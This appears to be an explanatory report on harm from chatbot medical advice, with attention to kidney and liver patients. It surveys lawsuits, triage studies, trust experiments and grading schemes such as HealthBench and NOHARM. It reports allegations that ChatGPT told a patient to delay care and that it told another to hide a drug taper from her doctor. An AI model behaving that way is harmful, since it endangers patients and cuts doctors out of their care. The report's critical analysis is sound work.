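Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 22 July 2026. He says that ChatGPT's advice kept him from getting treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs usually caused by a blood clot. He survived. The alleged error, failing to recognise an emergency, could also hurt patients with kidney or liver failure, although the case is not about those conditions.

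In 2025, Winters asked GPT-4o, a model since retired, about recurrent dizzy spells, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters story. He alleges that its advice was to stay at home and limit his movement. According to Quartz (2026), the alleged advice also included resting in a recliner and seeking professional help only after eight to ten more episodes. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which can be a sign of a clot in a vein, the response allegedly described this as unlikely to be dangerous, and he was in hospital the next day.

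Winters, who had been discussing his symptoms and test results with ChatGPT for months, also says that it advised him to see a doctor in earlier conversations but later stopped. If that's right, most of the studies of kidney and liver advice would have missed the problem, because they asked each question in a fresh session.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that treating chatbots as the whole explanation for people's medical decisions "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge". That is a fair point about causation in general, but it doesn't address whether GPT-4o told a man with dizzy spells to wait for eight more spells.

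The allegations differ on whether the advice delayed treatment of Winters's pulmonary embolism or helped cause it. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers, Winters says he had symptoms of the embolism for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. FindLaw, a legal information site, reports an allegation that one of his doctors attributed the embolism to lying still in the recliner. If he already had clots when the dizziness began, the advice delayed his treatment without starting the illness, but if the dizziness had another cause, the advice may have given him the clots. Both could be partly true, since lying still can help existing clots grow and new ones form, but only his medical records could show how much each contributed.

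His lawyers' account of the conversations appears more detailed than anything known about the Hyderabad cases, but it is one side's selection from months of messages, and no court has tested it. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. He also brings negligence and consumer protection claims. A trial could bring out the full record, including what he asked and what he left out, but a settlement probably would not.

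### Deaths after drug advice

The closest parallel to the Hyderabad transplant case is a death from epilepsy. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 after coming off lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI in October. In their complaint, they say she went from 400 mg a day to nothing (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the dose (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

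They also allege that ChatGPT told her to hide the plan from her doctor and continue it even after she had seizures. Ynet's *Don't Tell the Doctor* (2026), an Israeli news report, reports OpenAI's response that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

*Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) cites the family's law firm as saying that the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Such deaths are more common in people whose seizures are poorly controlled, so stopping lamotrigine very plausibly raised her risk. But they also occur in some people who take their medicine consistently, so the finding supports the parents' case without showing that she would have lived if she had kept taking the drug.

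Wan and the transplant recipient both stopped a medicine that had been working. Patients on such drugs often feel well and have normal test results, which makes the drug seem unnecessary. The same reasoning could lead a patient with cirrhosis to stop taking lactulose after a few months without confusion. Lactulose is a syrup that prevents encephalopathy by reducing the ammonia the gut absorbs.

In another case, CBS News reports, a Texas couple sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the death of their 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson. They allege that ChatGPT told him he could safely take kratom, a plant-based supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. The alleged advice concerned recreational drug use rather than treatment, so the case has less bearing on patients with organ failure. However, a damaged liver clears many sedatives slowly, which makes such mixtures more dangerous.

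A case from Delhi is closer to ordinary medical use. The Logical Indian reports a doctor's account of a patient who suffered internal bleeding after taking painkillers that a chatbot had suggested. According to the report, a proper investigation would have revealed the patient's high risk of bleeding. Many people with cirrhosis have such a hidden risk, from swollen veins in the gullet. But the account is second-hand and omits the drug's name and the patient's history, so little can be learned from it.

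### Kidney stones and a ketogenic diet

Some mistakes are noticed before anyone is hurt. Alex Rawdin, a 39-year-old financial adviser in Philadelphia, asked the chatbot Tomo to help him lose weight. It recommended a ketogenic diet, which is high in fat and very low in carbohydrate. Several weeks into the diet, he remembered that he had kidney stones and that his doctor had advised him to eat less animal protein. After he mentioned this, Tomo advised him to stop the diet. The New York Times reported his story in an article that Malaysia's The Star republished as *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026).

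Rawdin reported no injury, but he was in danger because ketogenic diets can make kidney stones more likely. They make urine more acidic and lower its citrate, which helps prevent stones. Kidney stones are not kidney failure, and most people who have them filter blood normally. As in the riskier cases, though, the chatbot didn't ask about his medical history. He happened to remember one relevant fact after a few weeks, but a man who didn't know he had kidney disease couldn't have told the chatbot about it.

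The same article describes Andrew Weir, a 50-year-old teacher in Colorado who uses ChatGPT to track his sodium and potassium. The chatbot has helped him eat fewer salty snacks and more broccoli, spinach and bananas, and his blood pressure has fallen. The same diet could cause dangerously high potassium in a patient on dialysis.

More than 500 readers told The New York Times about using chatbots for nutrition, and their accounts were overwhelmingly positive. Like the lawsuits, these accounts are not a representative sample. People who enjoyed using a chatbot may have been more likely to write in, and someone whose diet was slowly damaging their kidneys might have written just as positively.

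### Why these cases can't give a rate of harm

Nobody can reliably calculate how often chatbot advice harms people with kidney or liver failure. Published cases include only a small, unknown fraction of the patients harmed, and there is no reliable count of how many of these patients use chatbots for advice. OpenAI said in January 2026 that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, but that figure isn't limited to people with kidney or liver failure.

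Published cases alone can't show how often chatbot advice harms patients, because the share of cases that gets reported is unknown. Suppose a million people with kidney failure or cirrhosis use chatbots for advice over a year, and newspapers report two cases of serious harm. If one in ten cases becomes known, 20 patients were harmed, or one user in 50,000. If only one in a thousand becomes known, 2,000 were harmed, or one in 500.

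Finding out whether chatbots do more harm than good would require comparing patients who use them with similar patients who don't. An accurate rate of harm among chatbot users would not be enough, because without a chatbot some of them would have found equally bad advice on a website or chosen their food without any advice.

The number of cases is also weak evidence of which chatbot is safest. Nearly every case in which the chatbot is named involves ChatGPT, but it is one of the most widely used chatbots and the name people are most likely to mention. A rarely used chatbot that gave far worse advice could easily have no published cases.

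### Harm that nobody connects to a chatbot

Doctors discovered the bromide partly because the man's illness was so unusual. He had a negative anion gap, which has few causes, so his doctors looked for one. High potassium, by contrast, is routine in dialysis patients. A doctor treating it may ask whether the patient has been eating fruit, but has no particular reason to ask where the patient's meal plan came from. The harms that bad kidney advice would most often cause are therefore among the least likely to be published as case reports.

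Patients may also not tell their doctors that they followed a chatbot's advice. The man who took bromide first denied using any supplements, and he explained his diet only after treatment had cleared his mind. Someone with hepatic encephalopathy may not remember the conversation with the chatbot. Others may be embarrassed, or may not connect a chatbot's recipe with muscle loss that a doctor notices months later.

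A doctor who suspects that a chatbot harmed a patient has no obvious routine way to report it, comparable to the long-established systems for reporting drug side effects. The AI Incident Database generally adds a case only after a report has been published elsewhere. A case usually becomes public only if a doctor writes a paper, a journalist finds the patient or a family hires a lawyer. All three are more likely to happen after a dramatic injury than a slow one, so a dialysis patient who gradually becomes malnourished is unlikely to be recorded.

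### Harm wrongly blamed on a chatbot

An illness that follows a conversation with a chatbot may be a coincidence. If one adult in 2,000 has a pulmonary embolism each year, about 55 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health on a given day will have one that day by coincidence. Coincidence doesn't explain the specific advice Winters says he received, but timing alone is weak evidence that a conversation caused an illness.

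A chatbot can also be blamed for harm that arose because the patient asked the wrong question. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, a 2024 case report, describes a patient with disturbed vision after a heart procedure. The patient found ChatGPT's answers reassuring and got a late diagnosis of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. According to the report, ChatGPT would have said yes if the patient had asked directly whether the symptom could mean a stroke. The title's "caused by" is therefore rather strong, although a patient who knew to ask about a stroke would have had little need for the chatbot.

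People sometimes ask a chatbot to approve a decision they have already made. The man who took bromide had planned his experiment around his own theory. A patient who wants to stop a drug may ask a chatbot repeatedly until it gives an answer that supports stopping, then remember only that answer. In these cases the chatbot wasn't the source of the idea, but it may still have done harm if a firm warning would have stopped the patient.

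The full conversation, its date and the name of the model would resolve many of these doubts. Shah and Morrin (2026) published excerpts from a patient's messages with a chatbot that had appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. They note that such cases have mostly come from the news media. Excerpts let other doctors see both sides of an exchange, but only the parts selected for publication.

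For a kidney or liver patient, doctors would also need blood results from before and after the change in diet or medicine, and a list of everything else that changed. If a patient's potassium rose after they started a salt substitute and fell after they stopped, with no change in drugs or dialysis, that would be fairly strong evidence that the substitute caused the rise. The saved conversation would then show whether the chatbot had recommended the substitute.

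## Do people follow wrong answers, and how do chatbots compare with doctors?

People who read an inaccurate medical answer from a chatbot mostly believe it and say they would follow it. Users also often fail to get the right answer from a model that can produce it. AI systems now diagnose difficult written cases better than generalist doctors do, but most patients with kidney or liver failure already have a diagnosis and need to know what to eat and which doses to take.

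### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what ordinary people do with a chatbot's help. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to work through as if they were at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

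The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most relied on a web search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Participants then listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so they left it out in at least about half of the conversations where the model had named one.

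The control group was better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action. Only 43% of all responses were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the person left important information out of the first message, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

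Participants were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants left out many of the right conditions along with the wrong ones, so their lists were only slightly more accurate.

Given these results, most of the kidney and liver tests seem to overestimate how well chatbots would advise real patients, because the researchers usually supplied details that few patients would think to give. Using a second chatbot to play the patient doesn't solve the problem. When Bean's team tried this, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario didn't predict how real people had done.

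The experiment has two main weaknesses. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, whereas someone who is actually ill might try harder and would know more about their own body. The models are also more than two years old.

A newer study suggests that a chatbot can get some of the missing information by asking for it. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four got more information by asking follow-up questions, and their accuracy was 28% higher on average. If a patient with stage 5 CKD asks about protein, the most useful follow-up question would be whether they are on dialysis.

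### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested its triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) with 960 questions based on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that the chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to an emergency department.

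That figure comes from 64 answers about just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it did not underestimate the emergency in any of 128 answers. Across all six conditions, the rate would be 17%, so the figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

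The asthma answers are still worrying. In one, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress. Many kidney and liver emergencies are like this. A patient with cirrhosis who is slightly confused this morning may be in a coma tomorrow, though the study doesn't show how ChatGPT Health would handle that case.

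In borderline cases, the recommended urgency changed 13.3% of the time when the question mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. This could matter in hepatic encephalopathy, because a relative may be typing for the patient.

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use. A spokesperson said the product is built for conversations with follow-up questions and that only a limited number of people had access to it at the time (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026).

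Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) made and tested a similar criticism in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They noted that the original questions made the chatbot pick one of four letters and told it not to ask for more information. They gave five other models an asthma case of their own, 25 times requiring one of the four letters and 25 times letting the models answer in their own words. They also gave two of the models the original study's 16 versions of its asthma question. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

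| Model | Four letters | Free text | Original study's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 7 of 16 |

Having to choose one of four letters can't fully explain the wrong answers, and small differences in wording seem to matter a great deal. The first two columns show that three models that looked dangerous when choosing a letter were right every time in their own words. But the original questions also required a letter, and GPT-5.2 got all of them right, while Claude Opus got most of them wrong.

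Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. Across 17 scenarios, the models they did test chose the right urgency in only 70.1% of cases when the questions read like a patient's messages, compared with 63.6% in the exam format. The criticism is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it doesn't show that the product is safe.

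Later models have done better on related questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of four of 50 high-risk cases, compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

An older study, *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, had ChatGPT sort 150 invented messages to a kidney clinic by urgency. ChatGPT got 93% right, but it underestimated four of the 50 emergencies in the first round and one in the second. That would be a decent result for a tool that helps a nurse decide which message to open first, but a worse one for a patient at home, because no nurse would read the message later.

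### Can people tell a good answer from a bad one?

People mostly can't tell an AI's medical answers from a doctor's. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time, about what chance would produce.

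In the second experiment, people judged the answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The readers accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers, and their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly among the three types.

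The results are a little less alarming than they look, because an answer could be rated "low accuracy" without being wrong. This could happen if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate. The doctors' answers were also hurried forum posts, some barely grammatical, which made the AI look better by comparison. And the readers were only imagining themselves as the patient. Someone who has been on dialysis for five years would probably notice a bad potassium answer more often than these readers would.

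The finding about readers probably still holds, even though GPT-3 is obsolete. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make are likely to be at least as well written as GPT-3's.

People are especially likely to believe advice that sounds sensible. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports an experiment in which people trusted nurses more than chatbots, but their trust depended most on whether the advice was intuitive. Calling the chatbot an "AI nurse" did not raise trust. This is a problem for patients with kidney or liver failure, because several of the most harmful errors are intuitive. For example, eating less protein when the liver is failing sounds right to most people, including many doctors. Being told to eat more protein on dialysis also sounds wrong to someone who has spent years cutting down.

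People also act on advice from sources they say they don't trust. CTV News' *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* describes a Canadian survey in which only 27% trusted AI to give accurate health information, yet about half used it to get health information and around 38% had asked ChatGPT for treatment advice. People who followed AI advice were five times as likely to report that their health had suffered as a result. That ratio is weak evidence of how dangerous the advice was, because people with serious illnesses may be more likely both to follow such advice and to have something go wrong.

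### Do warnings change what people do?

Chatbots now rarely state that they can't give medical advice. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. About 1% of the 2025 models' answers contained such a disclaimer. The study didn't count suggestions to see a doctor, which chatbots still often make. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pataranutaporn, one of Shekar's co-authors, as saying that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the product more.

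It isn't clear that putting the warnings back would help. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study by a school student, showed 52 people short passages with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, or in bold at the end, or with no disclaimer. The placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people gave an average influence score of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the highest-scoring version, so these self-reports aren't very useful. Some participants took the warnings as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more, so a disclaimer could plausibly backfire.

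Teaching people which questions are risky looks more promising. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports a randomized trial with 592 Australians who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. People who watched a short animation rated their intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions at an average of 2.42 out of 5, compared with 2.69 for those who saw still images and 3.12 for those who saw neither. The trial measured intentions soon after the lesson, and people might act differently when they have a symptom such as a swollen abdomen.

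### Chatbots against doctors

The strongest evidence in favour of medical AI is about diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests in steps before it names a disease. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (Blanco, 2026) reports that there were 304 hard cases and that the physicians scored 22% without reference materials.

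These differences are large and would be hard to explain away. The hard cases are unfair to generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, but this is much less of a problem for the emergency cases. All the cases were simulated, so the results don't show what happens to patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a hospital study is planned.

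Breda and colleagues also found that the chatbot did better than doctors with real people's symptoms. For 517 of their Fitbit users, doctors read the conversation with the chatbot and wrote their own lists of likely diagnoses. The odds that the correct diagnosis was in the top five were 2.56 times as high for the chatbot as for the doctors. Unlike in normal practice, the doctors could not examine the patient or ask their own questions. The researchers also relied on users' later reports to determine the correct diagnosis.

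Better diagnosis could help the many people whose kidney disease or cirrhosis nobody has noticed yet. It does much less for a man on dialysis who wants to know whether he can have a baked potato. He needs someone who knows his last potassium result and can add up the nutrients in a day's food, and chatbots were weak at that kind of sum in the kidney meal-plan tests. A high score in diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot gives good dietary advice.

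### What patients would use instead

The ideal alternative is a dietitian who specialises in kidney or liver disease, but many patients never see one. In the United States, dialysis clinics must have a dietitian, though one may look after a hundred patients or more. But Kramer and colleagues (2018) estimated that about 90% of Americans with CKD who are not on dialysis never meet a dietitian. Medicare generally covers three hours of nutrition counselling for these patients in the first year and two hours in each later year. The benefit was designed for diabetes and kidney disease, so patients with only cirrhosis don't qualify.

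A chatbot is also available when clinics are closed. Medical Economics cites OpenAI data showing that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. Over 580,000 health messages a week come from places more than a 30-minute drive from a hospital.

Without a chatbot, most people would search the web. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) cites a survey of 2,002 people in which 95.6% had used a search engine for health questions and 32.6% had used an LLM in 2024. Bean's control group, which had much the same resources as people searching the web, did better than the chatbot users, so web search is a stronger alternative than it may seem. But the group's advantage was in recognising common illnesses, which many websites describe well. A search for "kidney diet" returns pages for several stages of the disease, and the patient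 has to work out which one applies. Older symptom checkers are weaker, with accuracy of only 20% to 40% in the studies Breda and colleagues cite.

Chatbots may be most useful for helping patients get more out of a short appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app, compared a basic chatbot with two versions designed to prepare people for a visit. People who used either of those two versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated all three versions similarly safe. A patient who arrives with a list of medicines and three questions about potassium could save a dietitian ten minutes, and they would probably notice a mistake on the list as they talked.

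### Trials in kidney and liver patients

Researchers have tested chatbots with kidney patients, but the two closest studies don't settle whether patients follow wrong answers or how chatbots compare with doctors. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients* reports a randomized trial in CKD that focused on whether patients got the information they needed, but a patient can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues compared a GPT-based tool with conventional dietary advice in haemodialysis patients, but the patients who followed the tool may already have been more careful. The cirrhosis studies by Yeo, Liu and Qian graded chatbot text and involved no patients.

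A trial of chatbot advice in dialysis patients would be fairly easy to run, because clinics already test these patients' potassium regularly. Researchers would need about 360 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share with high potassium. They would also have to record emergency admissions and muscle loss, since a chatbot could lower patients' potassium simply by making them afraid to eat.

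How a chatbot compares with usual care would depend on what that care is. A chatbot might well do worse than a good dialysis dietitian but better than the care many patients with cirrhosis get, which may be a leaflet or advice from a doctor who still restricts protein.

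## How do clinicians and researchers judge the severity of an error?

Hospitals usually grade an error by how much it harmed the patient. Researchers who test chatbots rarely have a patient, so they grade the harm the advice could do if somebody followed it. Experts tend to agree on whether advice is wrong but agree less on how much harm it would cause. The same answer can score well on one grading scheme and count as dangerous on another.

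### Scales from patient safety

The World Health Organization (WHO) grades harm in five levels. "None" means the patient has no symptoms and needs no treatment. Mild harm is minor or brief and needs little more than extra observation. Moderate harm requires further treatment or a longer hospital stay, or leaves a lasting loss of function. Severe harm shortens the patient's life, does major permanent damage or requires a life-saving intervention. The last level, death, applies if the error probably caused the patient's death or brought it forward.

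WHO wrote these levels for incidents that have already happened. Anyone who uses them for potential harm, as Barbonus's pharmacist did for drug doses, has to decide which possible outcome to rate. If a dialysis patient uses a salt substitute on one meal, the most likely result is no harm and the worst is death. Two raters who agree on the medicine could therefore choose opposite ends of the scale because one rates the most likely outcome and the other rates the worst.

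The NCC MERP index, named after the American council on medication errors that created it, also takes into account how far the error got.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error, but none occurred |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring or treatment to make sure no harm followed |
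| E | The patient had temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | The patient had temporary harm and had to go into hospital or stay longer |
| G | The patient had permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed an intervention to stay alive |
| I | The patient died |

An error can be placed in categories E to I if it may have contributed to the patient's harm or death. The index records past outcomes well, but the grade depends partly on luck. A tenfold overdose is category B if a pharmacist notices it before it reaches the patient, but the same overdose can be category I if nobody notices and the patient dies.

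Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to grade dangers before anything goes wrong. A team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. If a missing potassium warning scored 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for detection, the result would be 216. A slightly low calorie target scoring 4, 9 and 6 would also get 216, though only the missing warning is likely to kill a patient. The scores are rankings, so their product has no clear meaning. When the US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted the method for hospitals, it multiplied only severity and likelihood and made detection a separate yes-or-no question.

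Chatbot tests mostly grade only the severity of an error and leave out how likely someone is to notice it. This is a serious gap for kidney patients, because a wrong phosphorus total looks just like a right one.

### Physicians' verdicts on 888 answers

The simplest method designed for chatbots is to ask a doctor whether an answer is safe. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They used 222 questions about internal medicine, children's health and women's health that search engines suggest to the public, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Between September and December 2024, they typed each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of Claude (3.5 Sonnet), Gemini (1.5 Flash), ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Meta's Llama (almost always version 3.1).

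Physicians marked each answer acceptable or problematic without knowing which chatbot had written it. An acceptable answer had to be as good as one a board-certified specialist would write. If an answer was problematic, the physician also ticked the reasons from a list. One option was "unsafe", meaning that some part of the answer could harm a patient who acted on it.

The share of problematic answers was 21.6% for Claude, 27.5% for Gemini, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama. The physicians judged 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o wrote fewer problematic answers than Llama, but about as many unsafe ones.

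Severity judgments can depend heavily on the patient the rater has in mind, as one of the answers shows. Asked "How can I quickly lower my blood pressure?", Gemini suggested eating more potassium-rich food. That is sound advice for most people, but the physician objected that it could be harmful in CKD, and the paper gives cardiac arrest as the worst-case outcome. The question didn't mention kidneys, so another physician might easily have accepted the answer.

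The "unsafe" label has no levels of severity. The paper lists worst-case outcomes for a selection of faulty answers, ranging from a further delay in getting pregnant to the death of an infant. Draelos and colleagues stress that these are not necessarily the most likely outcomes. Only one physician assessed each question, marking all four chatbots' answers to it. The comparison between chatbots is therefore reasonably fair, since a strict physician would have been strict with all of them, but other raters could have produced quite different percentages.

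Broader labels are even harder to interpret. The BMJ press release *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports a study in which half of the answers from five chatbots were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. If the gap between problematic and unsafe answers was as wide in that study as in Draelos's results, far fewer than half of them could have hurt anyone.

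### Grading each action in NOHARM

NOHARM, a test of medical advice to doctors, has a severity level for every action an answer might recommend. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started from written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for help. They chose ten cases from each of ten specialties, including kidney medicine and gastroenterology, and altered the details to hide the patients' identities.

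The researchers then listed actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The list had 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9 on a scale that combines an established method for judging whether a treatment is appropriate with WHO's definitions of harm.

| Rating | What counts as an error | Potential harm | Weight in the score |
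|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Neither, because experts consider it uncertain | None assigned | ⅓ |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If they were not unanimous, it drops one level.

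Among 20 recent LLMs and four commercial tools for clinicians, the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, and this produced a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so every system they tested was safer than inaction. This comparison is useful for a doctor who can't reach a specialist, but less so for a dialysis patient, who already has a diet and may be better off keeping it than following a bad meal plan.

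Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because these values kept the ranking of the models stable. Nobody has shown that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and most patients would surely accept 24 mild errors to avoid one that could kill them.

### HealthBench and its latest scores

OpenAI's HealthBench is a collection of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. For each conversation, physicians list what a good answer should and should not contain, and each item is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grading model checks which items the answer contains. The score is the sum of those items' points divided by the highest possible total.

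The newer HealthBench Professional does the same for questions from clinicians. The original HealthBench also has two subsets. Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations, and Consensus keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives these scores for the models in ChatGPT.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
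| HealthBench | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5 on one version of the test and 31.4 on another. These scores don't measure what share of its answers are safe, because a harmless answer can lose most of its points for leaving out helpful details, while an answer with one sentence that could put the patient in hospital may lose only a few.

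In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (60.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.1%). It also listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5%, not 54.0%. The higher figure is for the version sold to developers, at its best-scoring effort setting, so an announced score may not apply to the chatbot a patient uses.

HealthBench can also miss dangerous advice. Draelos and colleagues point out that an answer loses points for such advice only if a physician thought of that danger when writing the criteria, and there are endless ways to give bad advice. NOHARM has a milder form of the same problem. Its researchers had eight LLMs suggest good and bad actions for each case, which made the list much longer, but a recommendation that matches nothing on the list still doesn't affect the score.

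### One answer, three grades

Suppose a man who has recovered from hepatic encephalopathy asks a chatbot what to eat. The chatbot gives the right protein target and advises small meals, a late snack and no alcohol. It tells him to keep taking his lactulose and to get urgent care if he becomes confused again. But it also tells him to cut down on protein if the confusion returns.

The NCC MERP index, adapted here from medicines to food, grades this answer by what happens after it is given. If a nurse reads the printout first and crosses out the line about protein, the error is a B. If the patient reads it and his confusion never returns, it is a C. If he eats less meat for a day and then goes to a clinic, where staff examine him and find no harm, it is a D. If he waits three days to see whether the diet works, while an infection gets worse, it could be an F (hospitalization), an H (intervention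 to sustain life) or an I (death).

Experts must rate the actions in advance to produce a NOHARM score. In this invented example, they give lactulose and urgent care the top rating, at 24 points each. The protein target and avoiding alcohol get 8 points each, and small meals and the late snack get 1 each, for a total of 66. They rate cutting protein a 2, or moderate harm, which has a weight of 8.

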